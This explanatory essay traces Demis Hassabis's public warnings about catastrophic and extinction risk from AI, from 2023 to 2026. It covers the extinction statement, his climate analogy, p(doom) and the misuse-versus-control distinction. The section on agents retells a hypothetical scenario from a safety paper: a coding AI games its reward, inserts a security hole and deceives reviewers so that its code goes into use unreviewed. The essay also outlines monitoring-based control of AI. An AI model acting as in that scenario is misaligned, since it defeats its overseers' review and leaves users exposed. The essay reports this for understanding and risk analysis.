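# Demis Hassabis on catastrophic and extinction risk from advanced AI

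## The warnings of 2023: the extinction statement and the comparison with climate change

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman and ran it until August 2026. He had previously been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a doctoral student in neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Its best-known systems include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company, now Google DeepMind, also builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and AI search features. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar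 Pichai.

Hassabis has consistently worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Since 2023 he has also publicly warned that such systems could do enormous harm.

These warnings concern two kinds of harm. A catastrophe is very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover, such as an attack that cuts off power or water to a whole country. Extinction means that humanity dies out. A person can consistently think a catastrophe fairly likely and extinction very unlikely, so it matters which one a warning is about.

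### Caution before ChatGPT

TIME's interview with Hassabis, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), appeared on January 12, 2023, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was a few weeks old and already famous. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the warning was not a reaction to a rival's success.

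Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things", an old Facebook motto for releasing a product first and repairing the damage afterwards. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. In the profile he warned of catastrophe but did not go as far as extinction.

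Hassabis told TIME that AI laboratories might soon have to stop sharing their findings openly, as they had long done, because some readers, including states, used the shared research without contributing to it. DeepMind's own record on this was mixed. In early 2022 it published Chinchilla, a study that showed developers were training many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. The company's internal ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms, but DeepMind went ahead, in part because other people already knew about the effect. Any laboratory can give that reason for almost any step. If each developer expects the others to go ahead regardless, caution by one of them achieves very little. This coordination problem recurs in everything Hassabis said about AI risk later in 2023.

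### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a signed statement of one 22-word sentence. It says that the world should make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war.

Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. So did both of his co-founders: Legg, still the company's chief AGI scientist, and Suleyman, who by then ran Inflection AI. Other signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the two main rival laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction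 Statement Press Release* (2023) said that the center had checked signatures by email or personal contact, and noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

It is easy to read too much into a signature on this text. The sentence ranks a risk among the world's priorities. It contains no probability, no date, no account of how AI would kill everyone and no policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, on the ground that even this is far too high when everyone's life is at stake, and so could someone who thinks extinction more likely than not. Supporters and opponents of a halt to AI development could sign it together. In fact Hassabis had refused, two months earlier, to sign an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. (The Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023)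 lists him among that letter's signatories. This is a mistake.)

CAIS deliberately kept the text short. It wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to let experts who worried about them see how many others did. Hassabis gave much the same reason for signing, telling the Guardian that October that he and others had wanted to lend credibility to the subject as "a reasonable thing to discuss". He later gave a fuller account to his biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby (2026) reports in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis thought carefully before signing and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because some prominent people were saying that there was no risk at all, and he thought it important for credible people to contradict them.

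Hassabis's signature is therefore good evidence that he took the possibility of extinction seriously in 2023. It does not show how likely he thought extinction was, and he has declined to give a figure ever since.

### The comparison with climate change

In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Hassabis told the Guardian that AI risk belongs with the other major global challenges, such as climate change (Milmo 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He said the world took too long to coordinate its response to climate change, and people are now living with the consequences. He argued that the world can't delay like that with AI, so work on international oversight should begin at once.

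He then sketched how oversight could grow. It would start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports on the state of climate science. Later he wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries would research AI safety together. One day there might also be a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He also imagined a safety mark for individual models, like the British Kitemark for consumer goods, which would go to models that passed 1,000 or even 10,000 tests.

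Hassabis named AI that helps people make biological weapons and the existential threat from super-intelligent systems as dangers. The Guardian also mentions crippling cyber-attacks, but as part of the summit's agenda rather than as something Hassabis raised.

The headline comparison was stark, and the interview around it was a good deal milder. Hassabis said that none of the usual regulatory analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, although existing institutions held lessons. He did not think that the systems of 2023 posed the danger. The next few generations might, once they had abilities such as planning and memory. Some people in the industry feared that AGI, or what they called "god-like" AI, was only a few years off, and Hassabis disagreed: he put AGI a long time away, while adding that the path to it was visible and that this was reason enough to start the discussion. (By August 2026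 he was telling his staff that it felt close at hand.)

### How far the analogy holds

Hassabis compared how seriously the world should take AI and climate change, and the consequences of coordinating late. He did not suggest that AI would do harm in the same way as a warming atmosphere, so objections that the harms differ don't address his comparison. It is harder to say whether an IPCC for AI would have fixed the delay he was worried about.

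The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC (2024), hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published literature, and other experts and governments review their drafts. The panel does no research of its own. It lays out options without telling governments which to choose, and it does not regulate anyone. The first stage of Hassabis's plan would therefore have placed no obligation on any AI company, including Google DeepMind. Nothing in the plan would have had the power to check on developers until the third stage, which he introduced with "maybe" and "one day".

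The dates also weaken the analogy. By October 2023 the IPCC had existed for 35 years, and the slow response to climate change that Hassabis regretted took place while the panel was publishing reports. The lack of such a body was not what held governments back for most of that time, and there is no obvious reason to expect that a similar one would have made them move faster on AI.

Still, there is a reasonable case for starting with a panel. Five days before the Guardian interview went online, Hassabis's former partner Suleyman (2023) made the same proposal at more length in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, co-written with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what they were being asked to regulate, and that a panel that stayed out of both research and policy would be cheap, impartial and achievable. On this view, the panel is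 a foundation for rules but does not replace them. Hassabis's phrase "build up from there" suggests that he saw it the same way.

But a panel like the IPCC needs evidence to assess. Climate scientists had long records of temperature and carbon dioxide, while in 2023 nobody had anything comparable for extinction from AI. Hassabis himself said the dangerous systems did not exist yet, so the case rested on reasoning about what future systems could do and whether people could control them. The IPCC also asks its authors to state in defined terms how certain they are of each finding, and it is hard to see how an AI panel could have done that for a risk Hassabis would not put a number on.

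Much of the existing evidence was inside companies. Suleyman and Schmidt saw this problem and hoped that a trusted panel would encourage firms to share more. But Hassabis had told TIME months earlier that open publishing might have to end. Both positions are defensible, since detailed instructions for building a powerful model can help people who would misuse it. But they conflict, because a panel that works from published literature gets weaker as the leading laboratories publish less.

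Governments eventually created something close to what he had asked for. The UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on July 1, 2026, almost three years after the Guardian interview, and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. By then there was more to assess, including what Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, described as growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The members also warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Hassabis's comparison had not addressed this difficulty. A climate panel could at least wait for measurements to accumulate, but if AI moves as fast as Hassabis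 expects, governments will have to act on much less evidence than the IPCC model assumes.

The pessimistic part of the analogy has held up best. By February 2025, Hassabis was citing climate change as proof of how hard it is to get countries to agree on anything, Axios (2025) reported from a summit in Paris.

### LeCun's charge and Hassabis's reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued in an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times that the warnings themselves were doing harm. According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he called the idea that today's AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous". He said that films such as *The Terminator* had taught people to expect a machine to seize power as soon as it is clever enough, but that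 intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. He also said that current models lacked planning, true reasoning and an understanding of the world, and that human-like AI would take several conceptual breakthroughs.

On October 29, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in a post on X of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he argued that fear of extinction leads governments to restrict AI research and development, and that heavy restrictions make it impossible to release open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A few companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control AI, an outcome he considered the real catastrophe. Andrew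 Ng, who had worked at Google Brain, said in the same week that big technology companies were exaggerating the extinction risk, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

Hassabis answered in a CNBC interview on October 31, disagreeing with most of LeCun's comments and denying that his company was seeking regulatory capture. He sorted the risks into three groups. Some harms, such as misinformation, deepfakes and bias, were already near. Bad actors might use general-purpose AI for harmful ends, which raised the question of who should have access to it. In the longer term, AGI itself posed a technical risk, because people might not be able to control such systems, give them the right goals and make sure that they kept to them. He wanted the discussion to happen well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

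This was a fair reply to the charge of fearmongering, since two of the three groups have nothing to do with machines taking over, but it did little to answer the charge of self-interest. Tests and certificates cost money, and a company the size of Google can absorb the expense far more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers. That is true whether or not Hassabis was sincere, and it would apply to his 10,000-test Kitemark. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same objection when he made a more detailed proposal in July 2026. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta's strategy depended on open models, although he had argued for openness for scientific and democratic reasons too. A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this decides whether the risk is real.

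Hassabis and LeCun agreed on much of the science. Both thought that the models of 2023 were not dangerous in this way, and LeCun had no doubt that machines would one day surpass people in most fields. They disagreed about whether it is enough that somebody can build safe AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun thought that AI is not a force of nature but something people design and are capable of designing well. Hassabis told Mallaby he agreed that a safe way of building AI probably exists, but said that nobody yet knows what it is, and that even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop half the world from building AI in some other way. LeCun's argument as reported does not adequately address this, because it shows that safe AI is possible, while Hassabis was worried about people who would not bother to build it safely.

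### A cautious optimist

Hassabis nevertheless told the Guardian that he was optimistic about AI because of what it could do for medicine and science, and that the world needed to find a "middle way" of managing it. He called himself a cautious optimist to Mallaby, saying he suspected that the risk was significant but thought that things would go well as long as people had the time to do the work properly.

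Hassabis's signature on the CAIS statement is compatible with his optimism. The statement is about how much attention the risk deserves, and his optimism is a forecast of what happens if the risk gets that attention in time. The forecast depends on that condition, however. In 2023 the laboratories were racing one another, and Hassabis's own was building the first Gemini model.

Hassabis rejected a pause as a way to buy time. He told Mallaby that only the people who signed the letter would have stopped, and that a useful pause would have to bind the whole world, including China, which nobody was in a position to monitor. Even during a ten-year moratorium, he argued, chips and data centres would keep improving. By the end, a lone programmer might own as much computing power as a present-day data centre, and the race would resume with far more competitors. This argument works against a pause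 in training alone, but it is weaker against one that also limited chip production, and it leaves out the safety research that people could do in the meantime.

Hassabis had some hope because only a few developers were at the frontier and their leaders all knew each other. LeCun, however, wanted to prevent advanced AI from being concentrated among so few developers.

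## A probability above zero, without a number, 2024 to 2025

From early 2024, interviewers kept asking Hassabis for his p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Each time, Hassabis said roughly that the probability is above zero and that nobody knows what it is.

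### Three answers

The hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked Hassabis about the risk in a February 2024 episode. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded his answer almost word for word in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun indicates that nobody knows. He called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk, but said he knew it was "non-zero" and wanted people to debate and research it carefully before the eve of AGI. He said preparing was worthwhile even if the risk was relatively small, but didn't specify how small.

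He also hoped to have a better answer in five years, by early 2029. But *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. If both forecasts are right, the better answer may come no earlier than AGI.

Hassabis gave the second answer in July 2025, almost two hours into an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Fridman asked for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, and Hassabis treated this broader question as one about AI. He said he had no number because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and he found the whole notion a little ridiculous. He said the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he called sobering. He said nobody knows what these technologies will be able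 to do, how fast they will take off or how controllable they will be. He concluded that the only rational approach was "cautious optimism", and that the world probably needed ten times more research to define and address the risks.

On December 4, 2025, Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, interviewed Hassabis at a summit in San Francisco. According to TeamDay's summary of the recording, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, Hassabis called p(doom) "non-zero" and percentages "nonsense because no one knows". He added that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that".

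Accounts of this third interview disagree about what he was calling non-zero. The Russian broadcaster RT, in *‘Catastrophic outcomes’ could accompany rise of advanced AI* (2025), applied the word to the possibility that advanced systems could "jump the guardrail", a loss of control that need not kill anyone. A blog post, *Demis Hassabis warns about AI* (2025), agrees with TeamDay that the question was about catastrophe in general, but also reports Hassabis warning that AI could exceed its limits and that nobody can quantify this. He probably discussed both catastrophe and loss of control within a few minutes, and RT combined them. He was more likely referring to p(doom), since his dismissal of percentages and call for resources closely match his earlier remarks about it. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* omits the exchange. Its "catastrophic outcomes" are cyberattacks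 on energy and water systems, and Hassabis's remark that such things are "probably almost already happening" was not an estimate of p(doom).

Under either reading, "non-zero" in December 2025 was not a statement about extinction specifically.

Hassabis's wording changed little over the two years. The only substantive addition was "non-negligible", which is stronger than "non-zero" because a one-in-a-billion chance is non-zero but negligible. He hedged the word with "probably", and it is missing from the accounts of the December interview, so its use is weak evidence that he had become more worried. His reasons changed more. In 2024 he cited disagreement among experts, and in July 2025 he cited unknowns in the technology itself. The later reason is better because experts sometimes disagree about questions that the evidence has mostly settled.

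### The argument for acting without a number

Taken together, the answers make an argument in five steps:

1. Leading experts disagree about the risk, so nobody knows how large it is.
2. A precise figure would claim knowledge that nobody has.
3. The risk is still above zero.
4. The stakes are enormous.
5. Research and precautions should therefore start before AGI arrives.

The conclusion is reasonable even without a number, as long as the research costs little compared with what it might save. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was similarly uncertain and accepted a similar argument. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they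 would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

Some of the steps in Hassabis's argument are weaker than its conclusion. Mowshowitz was disappointed that Hassabis would not judge between Hinton's arguments and LeCun's, and suspected that he was not being fully genuine. This criticism has some merit. Hassabis objected to LeCun's view because nothing would make everyone build AI safely, so he knew a little more than that the experts disagree.

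The argument also needs a risk large enough to matter, so "non-negligible" is more important to it than "non-zero". The chance that an asteroid destroys civilisation next year is above zero, and it justifies a few telescopes but not a reorganisation of the world economy.

### What "non-zero" leaves open

The following example is not from Hassabis, and its probabilities are invented. The world has about eight billion people. If the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die) is 8 million. At 10%, it is 800 million.

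Now suppose that delaying AGI by a year would let researchers remove a tenth of the risk, but that 5 million people would die in that year of diseases that AGI would have cured. At 0.1%, the delay saves 800,000 lives in expectation and costs 5 million, so it is a bad idea. At 10%, it saves 80 million and is clearly worth it. Both risks are "non-zero", and most people would call both non-negligible when everyone's life is at stake. (The sums count only people alive today. Anyone who also counts future generations will favour delay at much lower probabilities.)

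Hassabis told Fridman that the stakes were huge in both directions, and that without something like AI on the way he would be really worried for humanity, given climate change, ageing and scarce resources. If delaying AI also does harm, the right amount of delay depends on the size of the risk from AI. His answer that the probability is above zero is a good reason to do ten times more safety research, which need not slow anybody down, but it gives almost no guidance on how fast the laboratories should go.

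Individuals face a similar question. Gowers asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. Few people would ask themselves this about a one-in-a-thousand risk.

### Whether a number would help

Critics can fairly complain that nobody could ever prove "non-zero" wrong, but a figure would barely make Hassabis's view easier to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, holds vague experts accountable by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Hassabis has offered neither a measure nor a deadline. Harford points out, however, that waiting is a poor test of a prediction that everyone will die. If humanity is still here in 2036, that does not refute someone who gave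 a 10% chance of extinction by then, and if humanity is gone, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

Hassabis could, however, give odds on smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people, without pretending to know the probability of extinction. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause harms ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide evidence about the risk of larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

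Critics can also point out that he gives odds on other uncertain things. In a joint session with Amodei in January 2026, he put a 50% chance on AI with human-level cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI*. He told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that he had "a probability distribution around the timings" of AGI, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*. AGI has never happened either. Hassabis told Axios that it would probably take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo, and the dates of such breakthroughs can't be predicted from past trends.

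His defenders can reasonably reply that it is consistent to be fairly confident about when AGI will arrive and very unsure about what it will do. Researchers can measure what each generation of models does, compare it with the computing power used and extrapolate, but they have no record of human extinction to extrapolate from. A trend in capabilities also doesn't show whether people will be able to control the resulting systems, which was one of the three unknowns that Hassabis gave Fridman.

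That reply justifies withholding a precise figure, but not a rough one. Hassabis could give a range such as 1% to 20% without claiming to know much, and it would still rule out both extreme views. He has come close to giving one. On Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024 (*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*), he contrasted very famous people who see no risk with Hinton, who sees a lot, and placed himself "in the middle". Since Hinton's estimate is 10% to 20%, the middle could be anywhere from a fraction of one percent to nearly 10%. In the example of the one-year delay, that range covers both answers.

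Hassabis could also give two estimates, one for a world that races to AGI and one for a world that takes the time he thinks the work requires. A single p(doom) combines how dangerous the technology is with how sensibly people will behave. His optimism depends on people having enough time, so governments would learn far more from the gap between the two estimates than from either one alone.

Someone who knew that p(doom) was exactly 8% would still not know what to do first, or whether to worry more about terrorists with a capable model or about the model itself. Harford retells a similar story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes, or laptops and game consoles, would meet it.

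### The people who give figures

Other leaders at Google DeepMind have taken the same position as Hassabis. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, also signed the CAIS statement. Asked in August 2026 how likely extinction was, she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns*). She was equally sceptical about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036. Ibrahim's refusal to give a number is more consistent than Hassabis's, because she doesn't think anyone can really predict the future, good or bad.

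A month later the subject became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon publicly, gave a figure for the risk and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. On September 14 a former Google DeepMind employee also issued a warning, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Neel Nanda, a research scientist still at the company, gave an estimate that he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In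 October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, gave an estimate higher than Nanda's and urged companies to slow their largest training runs, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No date | Axios |
| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | EconoTimes |
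| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Royle |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | No date | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis | "Non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | "Doom", undefined | No date | Lex Fridman Podcast |

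The spread of estimates supports Hassabis's claim that nobody knows the probability, although part of it comes from people answering different questions. One person could consistently hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%, for instance, because the future can go very badly without everyone being killed. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Still, the guesses had an effect that three years of saying "non-zero" had not. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but other people hear it as a failure rate, and nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Mowshowitz had anticipated this in 2024. He thought refusing to give a number was a poor way to think about probabilities in private but plausibly smart public relations, given how people react to a specific figure. People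 can also misread Hassabis's wording, because "not zero" usually means "tiny" in ordinary speech. Someone who hears it from the head of an AI company may be more reassured than Hassabis intended.

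## Two risks: misuse and loss of control, 2025 to early 2026

In his 2023 reply to LeCun, Hassabis listed near-term harms such as deepfakes alongside misuse and loss of control. By mid-2025 he usually named only the last two. Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop it.

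This division is more useful to governments than "non-zero", because the two risks need different remedies. Keeping models away from terrorists reduces misuse, while preventing loss of control requires models that reliably follow their developers' instructions, and neither remedy addresses the other risk.

### How the pair took shape

Hassabis spoke to Axios in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The published interview, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, is mainly about the dangers of an AI race and the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate. Misuse comes up only in a passage on open source, where he asked how anyone could stop bad actors from "repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends". He also worried that agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, would be more powerful in the wrong hands. Earlier that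 month, in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, had announced that the company's safety framework would now address a separate danger, that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control.

In June 2025, Hassabis told CNN that he worried about AI falling into the wrong hands and about a lack of guardrails on autonomous models, according to Eadicicco and Stewart in *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. He called both risks important and challenging.

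He named the same two risks to Bloomberg Television in February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. This time he tied the danger of agents to their autonomy, saying that more independent systems would be more useful but would also have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend", as Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reported. He also worried that existing institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming.

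Hassabis's description of misuse hardly changed in that year. He said that bad actors "repurpose" a technology that others built for good ends. But he went from describing agents as something that makes misuse worse to describing them as a danger in their own right.

### Why one capability helps both sides

Researchers call a technology dual-use when it can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. For example, a chemist who designs medicines needs to know which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, and a poisoner needs the same information to find them. A developer cannot easily remove this knowledge for the poisoner without also removing it for the chemist.

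*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, gives the fullest account of how misuse could lead to large-scale harm. Hassabis leads the company but did not co-write the paper. Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue that societies currently prevent most deliberate mass harm in two ways: police and intelligence agencies make it difficult, and the threat of prison deters people from trying. Capable AI could weaken both by giving one person the expertise and labour of a large team and helping that person avoid detection, before institutions have had time to adapt. They consider biology more worrying than chemistry because a pathogen can spread by itself and the barrier to entry is fairly low.

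Attacks on energy and water systems, which came up in Hassabis's second Axios interview in December 2025, show how the mechanism works. Suppose a water company controls its pumps with software that contains an undiscovered flaw. A model good at reading code could find it. The company's engineer and an attacker might ask the model to look for flaws in exactly the same words, the engineer to repair them and the attacker to break in. If the model refuses both, the flaw remains until somebody finds it another way. If it answers both, the result depends on whether the engineer can repair every pumping station before the attacker reaches one.

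The attacker also needs fewer accomplices. A group that once had to recruit several specialists, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, could give most of the work to a model. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought existing models did not yet add meaningfully to anyone's ability to cause severe harm, but they noted reports that state-linked hackers were already using generative AI.

### Restricting access, and the open-weights problem

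Good and bad actors can make identical requests, so the developer has to look at who is asking. Hassabis proposes restricting bad actors' access to powerful systems while letting good actors do as much as possible with them. He framed this as a question to CNN, and in July 2025 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had not heard a clear solution.

Shah and colleagues write that a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations for signs of an attack, and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users. In the water example, the company's engineer would get the full model, but an anonymous customer would not. Removing a dangerous capability altogether would be better, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do this without damaging useful abilities.

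Almost all of this requires the model to stay on the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and run it. The developer can't monitor conversations or close accounts, and users can often remove the trained refusals with a modest amount of further training. If a company discovers a month after release that its model is excellent at breaking into water systems, it can withdraw a hosted model that afternoon, but it can do almost nothing about copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

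Hassabis feels this conflict more because he has supported openness. He told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent" of open science and open source, and DeepMind made AlphaFold available to the scientific community. But AlphaFold does one narrow job, so its developers could think through most of its uses before they released it, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model. In 2024 Hassabis thought that openness was still fine but would become dangerous in two to four years (2026 to 2028), or when systems became more agentic.

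Delaying the release of a model's weights is a partial answer. A developer could first give the model to utilities and security researchers, and publish the weights only after they had fixed the software flaws it found. This would work much less well for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to them in a few months.

A single company's restrictions also achieve little if its competitors have none, because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker can switch to the least secure model. Vetting may stop individuals, but Hassabis counts "rogue states" among the bad actors, and they may be able to steal a model's weights or train their own model. He suggested to Fridman that the United States and China, at least, might have to agree on some basic standards, and the remedy would not work without something of this kind.

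### Why agents get built anyway

Hassabis told Axios that powerful agentic systems will come because they will be more useful, economically and scientifically. Booking a whole trip is more useful than suggesting a hotel, as is planning and running a series of experiments compared with explaining how to run them.

The forecast is probably right, but Hassabis was partly describing his own plans. Eadicicco and Stewart report that Google was working towards agents, including what Hassabis called a universal assistant that would accompany people everywhere.

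Autonomy makes deviations from the designers' intent more dangerous because it removes a human check. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may notice the problem before acting on it. An agent acts on its own output, often much faster than anyone can review it, and each action builds on the last.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a system that writes software. Its developers want good code, but they reward it according to how many of its changes go into use. The system learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. At first, this only produces some mediocre code. Then the developers, pleased with the results, give it more permissions and supervise it less. It inserts a security hole that later lets it put code into use without review. It deceives the reviewers because doing so helps it reach the goal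 it learned, not because anyone programmed it to deceive.

The researchers were unsure how likely the worst version of this is. They considered flawed rewards very common and expected models to become good at planning. But they had not yet seen a model acquire an unintended goal and pursue it over a long period, and they rated that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In February 2026 Hassabis said that AI systems at the time could plan over the short term but not really over the longer term, according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026). That limit was somewhat reassuring then, but less so after the agent hacking incidents that summer.

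### What "guardrails" means

Hassabis usually calls the remedy "guardrails". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked how people could keep increasingly autonomous systems under their control and doing what people want. In his speech in New Delhi, he proposed using the scientific method to understand what the systems can do and to build "good guardrails and monitoring systems", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026).

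In these remarks, Hassabis described a result but not how to achieve it. A guardrail could be part of the model's training or a separate program that blocks certain actions, and he did not specify which he meant. He also did not say who would decide whether the guardrails were good enough, or whether a company would have to stop if they were not. It is unclear who "we" are when he talks about systems serving the purposes that we want, since the developer, the customer and the public may want different things.

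His colleagues' paper (Shah et al.) gives some of the engineering detail and proposes two lines of defence. Developers would first try to train a model with the right goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. In case that fails, they would also treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. The researchers acknowledge that this is a research agenda with many open problems. The word "guardrails" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a standard product that developers only have to install.

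Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation* reported that Hassabis was nonetheless confident in New Delhi that the best minds would solve the technical risks if they had enough time. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was much less hopeful when commenting on the April 2025 paper. He told Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, that people were far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them, if control was possible at all. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Hassabis's confidence depended on having enough time, and he said at the same summit that AGI might arrive within five years.

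### Which risk is worse

Fridman asked Hassabis whether he worried more about people abusing AI or about AGI itself. Hassabis replied that the two risks "operate over different timescales" and are "equally important to address". He said that he had ordinary misuse in mind, and that the control problem would grow as systems became more agentic and closer to AGI. This implies that misuse comes first. Fridman said that he tended to worry more about the humans.

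Hassabis has called misuse and loss of control "equally important to address," but he has not compared how likely or how deadly they are. His answer would not help a government decide how to divide a fixed budget between them.

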